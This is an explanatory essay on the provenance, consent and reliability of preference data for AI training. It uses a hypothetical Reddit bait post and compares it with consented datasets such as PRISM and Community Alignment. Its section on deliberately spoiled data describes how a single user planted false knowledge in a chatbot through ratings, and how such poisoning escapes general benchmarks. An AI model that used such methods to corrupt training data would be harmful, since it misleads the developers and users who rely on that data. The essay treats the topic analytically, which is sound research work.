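Provenance is the record of who made the data, under what conditions, and what happened to it afterwards. People can object to how a company used their words only if someone can trace where the words came from. Forum comments lose most of their provenance by the time a model is trained on them, even if nobody is trying to hide anything.

### What happens to Nadia's reply

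Suppose Nadia's reply about her mother, who cleaned offices, gets 75 net votes. A second company later trains a reward model on the reply without knowing about the bait.

Anyone on the forum can see the text, Nadia's username, the time and the votes. Only the employee who wrote the post and perhaps his colleagues know that it was bait, and Nadia knows that she meant what she wrote. The forum has no field for either of these facts, so no copy of the thread will include them.

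Volunteers and researchers copy Reddit posts into large archives. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used two of these archives, Pushshift and Arctic Shift, to collect 931,640 posts from forums about AI. Suppose an archive copies Nadia's reply within an hour, and the next day she deletes it because her mother's old colleagues might recognise the story. The archive may still have its copy. Zhang and colleagues discarded posts marked as removed or deleted, but this catches a deleted post only if the archive has checked it again since the deletion. They also discarded posts with little or no text, and were left with 335,647, about 36% of the original number.

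A company can also pay Reddit for a direct feed. According to Reddit's complaint in a lawsuit against Anthropic, companies with a license receive automatic notice when a user deletes a post, so they could remove Nadia's reply too. They still wouldn't learn from the feed that the post above it was bait. Paying for a license might make them trust the thread more, although the license shows only that Reddit agreed to sell it.

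Suppose the second company fills gaps in its feed from the archive and so recovers the reply that Nadia deleted. It removes the usernames to protect people's privacy and pairs the replies by their votes. Nadia's reply has 75 votes and the careful explanation of how customs differ has 60, so the company stores the bait post as the prompt, Nadia's reply as chosen and the explanation as rejected. Without usernames, readers of the dataset can't look up Nadia's account. But the company also can't easily find her reply if she asks for its removal, and it can't tell whether one person wrote five of the replies.

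Training on the pair slightly changes many of the numbers inside the reward model, perhaps so that it scores personal stories a little higher, but the model doesn't keep the pair as a separate record. The numbers would have changed in the same way if Nadia had invented her mother's job, or if a program had written the reply.

### What dataset documentation covers

In 2018 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the dataset's creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, and how they collected and cleaned it. Some questions cover whether the people in the data knew about the collection, consented to it, and can withdraw.

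If the employee's company answered these datasheet questions honestly, it would have to reveal the bait. The second company doesn't know about the bait, so it could answer honestly and write only that the data came from public Reddit threads whose users it had not contacted.

Even simple facts about datasets get lost when people copy them. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the history of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no license for more than 70 percent of the datasets, and more than half of the licenses they did list were wrong. People who copy datasets will probably also lose track of how the organiser prompted a judgment.

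*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by the same group, examined about 14,000 websites whose text appears in large training collections. Many sites use a file called robots.txt to set restrictions on crawlers, the programs that copy web pages. In the C4 collection, more than 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

"Consent" is a slightly misleading word here, because robots.txt records the wishes of whoever runs the site. Reddit can block a crawler and sell the same posts to another company regardless of what Nadia wants.

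A preference dataset would need to record much more about how each judgment came about. For Nadia's pair, an honest record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who started the thread | A developer's employee, posing as an ordinary user |
| Whether he held the view he posted | No |
| What participants knew about the data collection | Nothing |
| Who or what wrote the replies | Chosen: an unverified account. Rejected: unknown |
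| What question the voters answered | None, since people could upvote for any reason |
| What voters could see | All the replies and their current scores |
| How many people saw the post and replied | 1,000 saw it and 44 replied |
| Whether the replies are still online | The author deleted the chosen reply |
| What the authors agreed to | Public posting only |

The employee's company could easily fill in most of this, but has an obvious reason not to. The second company could fill in only the parts about votes and deletion. It could also replace each username with a code and keep the key private, so it could find all of Nadia's comments without revealing her name to the dataset's users.

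The table has no entry for sincerity because the developer can't observe it. Asking Nadia a week later whether she still stood by her reply would give some evidence, though someone who lied the first time could lie again.

### Planted posts and bought votes

Companies now have a commercial reason to fake forum posts. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant disguised marketing on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention them. Koebler reported that after the peptide spam on r/biohackers, the moderators announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy, which also applied to honest users.

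Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points to a seller advertising upvotes at $0.02 each. Novaknown is a little-known site, and an advertisement doesn't prove that the votes work. But if they do, spending 32 cents on 16 upvotes would lift the explanation from 60 votes to 76 and reverse the label on Nadia's pair.

Reddit responded in March 2026 by introducing an "App" label for automated accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). It said it was removing around 100,000 accounts a day and might ask accounts that behave like bots to confirm that a person runs them. It was considering passkeys, biometric checks and government ID, preferably run by outside companies so that Reddit wouldn't learn who its users are.

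*Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by July Reddit's AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, and that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20 percent in a year. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) put the number of fake votes removed at nearly 2 million a day. These figures come from Reddit and suggest that it is catching a lot, but the number of posts and votes caught doesn't show how many got through.

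Verifying that users are human also wouldn't catch the employee who posted about shoes, because he is human. Reddit lets each forum set its own standards for AI-written text, so a verified person could paste in a chatbot's replies wherever the moderators allow it.

Outsiders have trouble telling a paid promoter from a fan. Vijeh analysed 51,129 comments from six forums about knives for a personal project, *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* (astroturfing means faking grassroots support). In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5 percent of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3 percent of the brand mentions, compared with 7.9 percent expected by chance. For one brand, the figures were 31 percent and 8 percent.

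Those accounts were about four and a half years old and active in as many forums as a comparison group, so although the pattern looks suspicious, their owners may just love the knives. Vijeh concludes that the data shows concentration but not who paid for it.

### People who spoil data on purpose

Some people who object to AI training try to spoil the data. Zhang and colleagues studied Reddit forums and found 3,312 anti-AI actions that users had discussed or reported. In forums devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, more than half of these actions targeted crawling or training data, mostly by altering images so that models learn less from them. Deliberately feeding false material to models made up only 4.6 percent.

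Some of the spoiled material has reached real collections. Zhang and colleagues traced 564 documents from three such sources to Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and one page to FineWeb, a published training dataset. That is a tiny amount, and they didn't show that it changed any model. More worryingly, a public cleaning process accepted code samples from one tool almost as often as real code, even though about two thirds of the samples contained errors such as invented facts or broken logic. Such processes mostly check whether a document looks right and do little to check whether it is correct.

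Ratings, like text, can do harm. Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user could plant false knowledge in a chatbot using only ordinary prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, if the developer later trained on those ratings. In one test, which used false knowledge about an animal that doesn't exist, the model preferred the planted answer on 5 percent of questions before training and on as many as 65 percent afterwards. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the problem.

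The model was small, and the planted ratings made up a tenth of its training data. One user of a popular chatbot probably couldn't supply such a large share. But adding honest ratings on other subjects only partly weakened the effect, presumably because few of them concerned the false claim. A company therefore can't rely on many sincere users to offset a dishonest one if they never discuss the same subject.

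These findings weaken the argument that disguise stops people from steering a model. Marketers and opponents of AI now assume that anything public may end up in a model, so they could post false material in a staged quarrel without suspecting it was staged.

### Who may sell or copy a thread

Under Reddit's user agreement, Nadia still owns her reply, but Reddit may license it to other companies and remove metadata such as her username and the time. Fast Company Middle East, citing Reuters, reports that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. It also quotes an analyst's estimate that a license for OpenAI could bring in another $40 to $50 million. Novaknown points out that the people who wrote the posts receive none of Google's money.

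Reddit has also sued companies that it accuses of taking posts without a license. It filed its case against Anthropic on June 4, 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, alleging that the company had copied Reddit content to train its chatbot, Claude. Reddit made five claims under California law:

- breach of contract
- unjust enrichment
- trespass to chattels, which here means interfering with Reddit's servers
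- interference with Reddit's contracts with its users
- unfair competition

Anthropic argued that the case was really a copyright dispute and moved it to federal court. On March 30, 2026, a federal judge sent it back to the state court in San Francisco.

That order decided only where the case would continue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the parts that sound like a verdict, including a statement that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, rest on allegations Anthropic has not yet had to answer. As of late September 2026, no court had ruled on whether Anthropic did anything wrong. The order still matters because AI companies have defended themselves in copyright cases by arguing fair use, which is not a defence to breach of contract.

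In a separate case, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss Reddit's suit against SerpApi, which Reddit accuses of scraping its content to sell to the AI search company Perplexity (Law360, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*).

Reddit's case against Anthropic partly concerns users' interests. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the judge referring to "privacy covenants owed to users", meaning promises Reddit made to them. But the claims belong to Reddit, so a win wouldn't automatically give Nadia any money or any say over her reply. It would help her even less against the employee, who could read the replies under his own post like anyone else.

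### What companies must disclose

If Nadia lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) probably covers her reply, since her username and her mother's job could identify her. What the company must tell her, and when, depends on how it got the reply. If it collects the reply directly from her, it must tell her at the time who is collecting it and why. If it gets the reply elsewhere, it normally has up to a month to inform her, and may skip the individual notice if that would take disproportionate effort, provided it takes other steps such as publishing the information.

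The second company could try to use that exception, because contacting everyone in a huge archive would be very difficult. The employee's company would have a much weaker case. It prompted Nadia's reply itself, so it probably had to tell her about the data collection when she wrote it, which would have ended the disguise.

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. The official template covers every stage of training, including the use of preference data. Companies must, for instance, state whether they licensed private data and list the websites from which they scraped the most text. Large companies must list the top 10 percent of sites by amount of content scraped.

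Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the developers bought or licensed the data, whether it contains personal information, and when they collected it.

A reader of these summaries could learn that a company had used Reddit, but neither law specifically requires companies to explain what prompted the posts. The employee's company might describe its staged quarrels as "public forum discussions collected in 2026", which would be accurate but would hide the company's role in starting them. Nadia also couldn't find out whether a particular model was trained on her reply, because the summaries describe whole collections.

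### Deletion after training

US regulators have sometimes forced companies to destroy models as well as data. The Federal Trade Commission did this after the Cambridge Analytica quiz, and again in 2021 with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts despite promising to delete them. The settlement required it to delete the photos it had kept and the facial recognition models built from users' pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete algorithms built from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

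European regulators may have a similar power. In December 2024, the board that coordinates them said they could sometimes order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

Ordering a company to destroy a model is a strong deterrent, because the company loses what it gained by breaking the rules. But the American cases involved fairly specialised products. A company could replace a reward model fairly easily, but replacing a leading language model would cost far more. By the time of an order, other developers might also have trained their own models on its output, and the order wouldn't cover those models.

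Removing only Nadia's influence would be fairer to the other contributors, but it is technically hard. To see why, suppose a toy reward model stores only one number, the gap between its scores for replies A and B, which starts at 0. Each time someone chooses A, training raises the gap by 1 minus the probability the model had given that choice.

1. Nadia chooses A. The model gave this a probability of 0.5, so the gap rises by 0.5.
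2. Omar also chooses A. With a gap of 0.5, the model now gives this a probability of about 0.62, so the gap rises by only 0.38, to 0.88.

Subtracting Nadia's 0.5 leaves 0.38, but if she had never taken part, Omar's choice would have raised the gap from 0 to 0.5. The subtraction is wrong because her choice also changed how much the model learned from his. A real model has billions of numbers and may learn from millions of choices, each of which affects all the later ones.

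The sure way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her data. Developers can do this with less computation if they split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, since they then need to retrain only the model that used her data. But each model learns from less data, which can make it worse.

Most other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model until it stops revealing the unwanted information, which can hide the information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. Storing the models' numbers less precisely, which developers often do to save memory, raised the figure to 83 percent.

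Preferences are even harder to check than facts. If a language model had learned the text of Nadia's reply, a tester could ask it about the cleaner's daughter and see whether it repeated the story. A reward model only gives scores, so it can't repeat the story. Her reply may have made it score personal stories very slightly higher, but thousands of other replies may have done the same, and no test question would separate her contribution from theirs.

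## Disagreement collected with consent

A developer who asks people openly can record who answered, what they agreed to, and how to find their answers. These records make the data much easier to trace and delete, but the answers may still be poor. Someone defending disguised collection could argue that people are more honest when they don't know they are giving data.

### The case for provoked data

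People behave differently when they know they are training an AI. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make such offers. Across five experiments, these participants changed how they played to teach the AI to be fair, even when they couldn't benefit from it. According to Government Technology, they were still playing this way two or three days later, after the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI.

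These answers would be misleading for a company trying to predict how people bargain, but a company deciding how its own model should bargain might prefer them, because the people giving them were thinking about how an AI should behave.

Paid raters may also give the answers the client wants. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers in the Global South who suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they might otherwise lose their pay. For example, a worker who finds shoes indoors disgusting might pick the reply saying that customs differ because she expects an American client to like it. The review doesn't estimate how often this happens. Forum users have no client to please, but fear of downvotes can also stop them from saying what they think.

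The same review reports that volunteers are often 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on specialised data. But it later attributes this figure to people with direct experience of the subject, so the gap may be due more to their knowledge than to the lack of pay.

Paid labeling also excludes many people who don't have a computer. Munir and colleagues report that about 60 percent of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, and that most annotation tasks are unusable on one. Many of these people could still post on a forum.

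The best argument for provoked data is probably that people without an opinion can ignore a thread, while paid raters usually have to answer.

### Answers made up on the spot

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no real opinion about. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers have largely ignored this. They found that one person in PRISM, an open dataset of chatbot conversations, had rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

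The researchers examined 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no preference in 25 of these cases and had probably formed one on the spot in another 14. For instance, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers had searched for large changes, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

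Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking figure comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of 150 prompts, chosen to elicit disagreement, that 100 people rated for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters and labeled each prompt by whether most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the less consistent half changed the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points.

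Both figures look too high. According to the paper's appendix, using only the consistent raters changed 17 labels, or 11.3 percent, and using only the inconsistent raters changed 11. The 18.6 percent seems to come from adding the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

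The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how widely a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how widely they vary across randomly chosen prompts. Someone who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a dangerous one 90 would look inconsistent, even if they considered both ratings carefully. Removing such people could make the data worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether their filter would improve a reward model.

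Their evidence on wording is more convincing. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the test used only three pairs of prompts.

The format of a question also affects which answer people prefer. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge the same chatbot answers twice, by rating each answer separately and by choosing between two. The two methods gave the same preference only 60 percent of the time. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference" under one method, and the students directly contradicted themselves in about 12 percent of cases.

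People may also invent the reasons for their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain each choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed the swap in 91 percent of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Because the swap came after the choice, the result doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, but it gives developers a reason to be cautious about written explanations, including those in online arguments.

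None of these studies tested whether provoked answers are more stable. Nadia, who replied to the post about shoes, may also have formed her opinion while typing. People who don't care about shoes are less likely to reply, but a survey can also help screen them out by offering a "no opinion" option.

Researchers running an open study can also ask the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 percent of the questions in a $5,000 labeling job would cost another $250. It would be much harder to show Nadia the same bait a month later without making her suspicious.

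### PRISM: inviting people to be controversial

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, set out to collect disagreement openly. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and told them about the study before asking for their consent. The study then worked as follows:

1. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, including their age, religion and ethnicity. They described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave.
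2. The researchers asked each participant to hold six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two had to concern something important to the participant, and two had to be about something "controversial or where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".
3. Up to four chatbots answered the participant's first message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system stored this as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that people wouldn't base later ratings on earlier scores.
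4. The conversation continued with the highest-rated chatbot, which now offered two answers at a time.
5. Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their choice and described what an ideal conversation would have been like.

This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models, nearly 4,900 of them about values or controversies such as abortion, immigration and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. A code links each rating to the participant's profile, so researchers can check whether, for example, religious and non-religious people prefer different answers about abortion.

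The researchers deliberately gave no guidelines for what counts as a good answer, which left participants less to guess about what the client wanted. Participants were paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. This comes to £10.50 per person, or roughly £16,000 in total, before fees and the cost of running the study.

The participants all spoke English, and white, Western and educated people were overrepresented. They also argued with chatbots instead of each other, so PRISM shows which answers people liked but not how they respond to a human opponent. And because participants wrote their own messages, usually only one person rated each set of answers. If a Catholic and an atheist rate answers to different questions about abortion, the difference in their ratings may be due to the questions.

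### Community Alignment: many people, the same question

Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses this last problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choices for 44 percent of them all. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

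The researchers had first noticed that chatbots offer people too narrow a choice of answers. Among people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss, some would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer offered is secular, the dataset can't record that anyone wanted a religious one.

To see how common this was, they surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and tested 21 language models on the same prompts. The models' English answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences, because they consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, none of a model's four answers reflected traditional values, or none emphasised economic and physical security.

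As a remedy, the researchers asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. In a separate experiment, models trained on comparisons between such answers learned to favour a chosen set of values, while models trained on ordinary answers barely changed. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and graded the results, so the experiment shows only that the training worked by the judge's standards.

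Human arguments contain views that a chatbot might not offer, which is an advantage of both found data and bait. Varied model answers can supply some of these views if the model knows about them.

### The Habermas Machine: deliberation in stages

PRISM and Community Alignment collect judgments from people who never respond to one another. The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, has people respond to a group's views in writing. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* describes how participants write down their opinions on a subject such as immigration and the AI drafts statements that the whole group might accept. Participants then rank and criticise the drafts, the AI revises them, and a final ranking determines the winner.

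The AI drafts many more statements than it shows. It chooses which ones to show by simulating an election among the participants, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together, according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The preference was modest, at 56 percent, where 50 would mean no difference, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*.

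This procedure gives a developer opinions, rankings and objections from the same people on the same question. It also brings their opinions closer together, and a statement that everyone can tolerate may omit what they disagree about, so anyone studying disagreement should keep what participants wrote before they saw the first draft.

Participants in such a process don't necessarily choose the questions. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to help shape AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps ones started outside the tech industry.

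### Why individual labels are better than a majority vote

When people disagree about a question, a developer should store each person's answer. For example, ten people might compare two replies about whether to wear shoes indoors. Six live in homes where nobody does, and they all choose "take them off". The other four live in homes where everyone does, and they all choose "keep them on".

| What the developer stores | What a reward model can learn |
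|---|---|
| The majority's choice | "Take them off" wins |
| All ten choices | "Take them off" wins 60 percent of the time |
| All ten choices and each person's household | The two kinds of household disagree completely |

Training on all ten choices brings the gap between the two scores to about 0.41, as it would for any 60–40 split. If the developer stores only the majority's choice, that pair sets no limit on the gap. A gap of 3 fits the stored choice better than 0.41 does, although it predicts that 95 percent of people want shoes off.

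With individual labels, the developer can also adjust the result for a different population. If he later launches the chatbot in a country where 70 percent of people wear shoes at home, he can give the four people in the second group 70 percent of the total weight, and "Keep them on" wins. He couldn't do this if he had recorded only the majority's choice.

The choice of raters can matter a lot. Munir and colleagues cite research in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

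A majority vote still makes sense when a question has a correct answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give the example of counting how often the name Susan appears in a document, where disagreement means someone miscounted. But they also describe researchers who worked so hard to make raters agree about violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

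Keeping every answer doesn't show which ones people meant. The person who gave three different ratings to the reply to "Hello" would look like three people with different tastes if the dataset didn't identify raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available to researchers often don't identify raters reliably. A developer needs both a code for each rater and some repeated questions to tell disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency.

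### Consented labeling, found data and bait compared

| | Consented labeling | Found data | Bait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | People may perform, please the client or answer without an opinion | People wrote for their own reasons, but not in response to the current model | People react naturally to a post that is itself fake |
| Knowledge of who answered | Potentially detailed, as in PRISM | Usually just a username | Usually just a username |
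| Correctability | The developer can repeat questions, reweight answers and contact people | The developer can filter and reweight, but usually lacks the information to do it well | As for found data, and follow-up questions may expose the disguise |
| Cost | About £10.50 per person in PRISM, and far more for large commercial projects | Low per comment, though a license may be expensive | Low at first, but exposure could lead to lawsuits, bans and unusable data |
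| Harm | Usually small if pay is fair and people can skip upsetting topics | People lose control over their words | Deception, wasted time, distress and less trust in the forum |

Labeling with consent does best on everything except realism and sometimes cost. Realism matters less than it seems if developers don't know whose reactions they have recorded. Unless they know the response rate on each side, they can't correct for the people who didn't reply, even if the replies they have are sincere.

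Found data is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to see how people argue when nobody is studying them. It has many of the same gaps as data collected with bait, but collecting it doesn't require starting another argument.

### What an open design can match

An open study could reproduce much of the staged quarrel about shoes. The developer would invite people to a private forum and tell them in advance that their comments and votes will help train an AI, and that his newest model will write some of the replies, without saying which ones. At the end he would identify those replies and let people withdraw their data before training. He would get arguments between real opponents and reactions to his newest model's answers, and participants wouldn't know which replies he was comparing.

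Another open experiment suggests a way to collect preferences during an argument. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive political conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to word messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly as a result, and neither changed their position on the policy they discussed. Users could accept, edit or ignore each suggestion. With their permission, a developer could record these choices as preferences between the user's wording and the model's.

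A general notice may make people's behavior only slightly less realistic. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), a follow-up to the ultimatum game study, let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, but most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Because the readers had chosen to read, they may have already cared more about fairness.

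This is only partly reassuring, because the notice had little effect on people who ignored the details, and their consent was not very informed. Longer explanations didn't solve the problem in a second experiment. A developer could instead ask participants, before they start, to say in their own words what their data is for. Some would then behave differently, so the developer should record what each person knew.

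An open study can't capture how people react when they don't know anyone is collecting data. It also misses people who would never sign up, and participants may argue differently in a private forum than in a community where they have a reputation to protect. Paying more or recruiting more widely would bring in some of the missing people, but not those who object to training AI at all. Bait posts can record the reactions of those who object, but only by denying them the chance to refuse.
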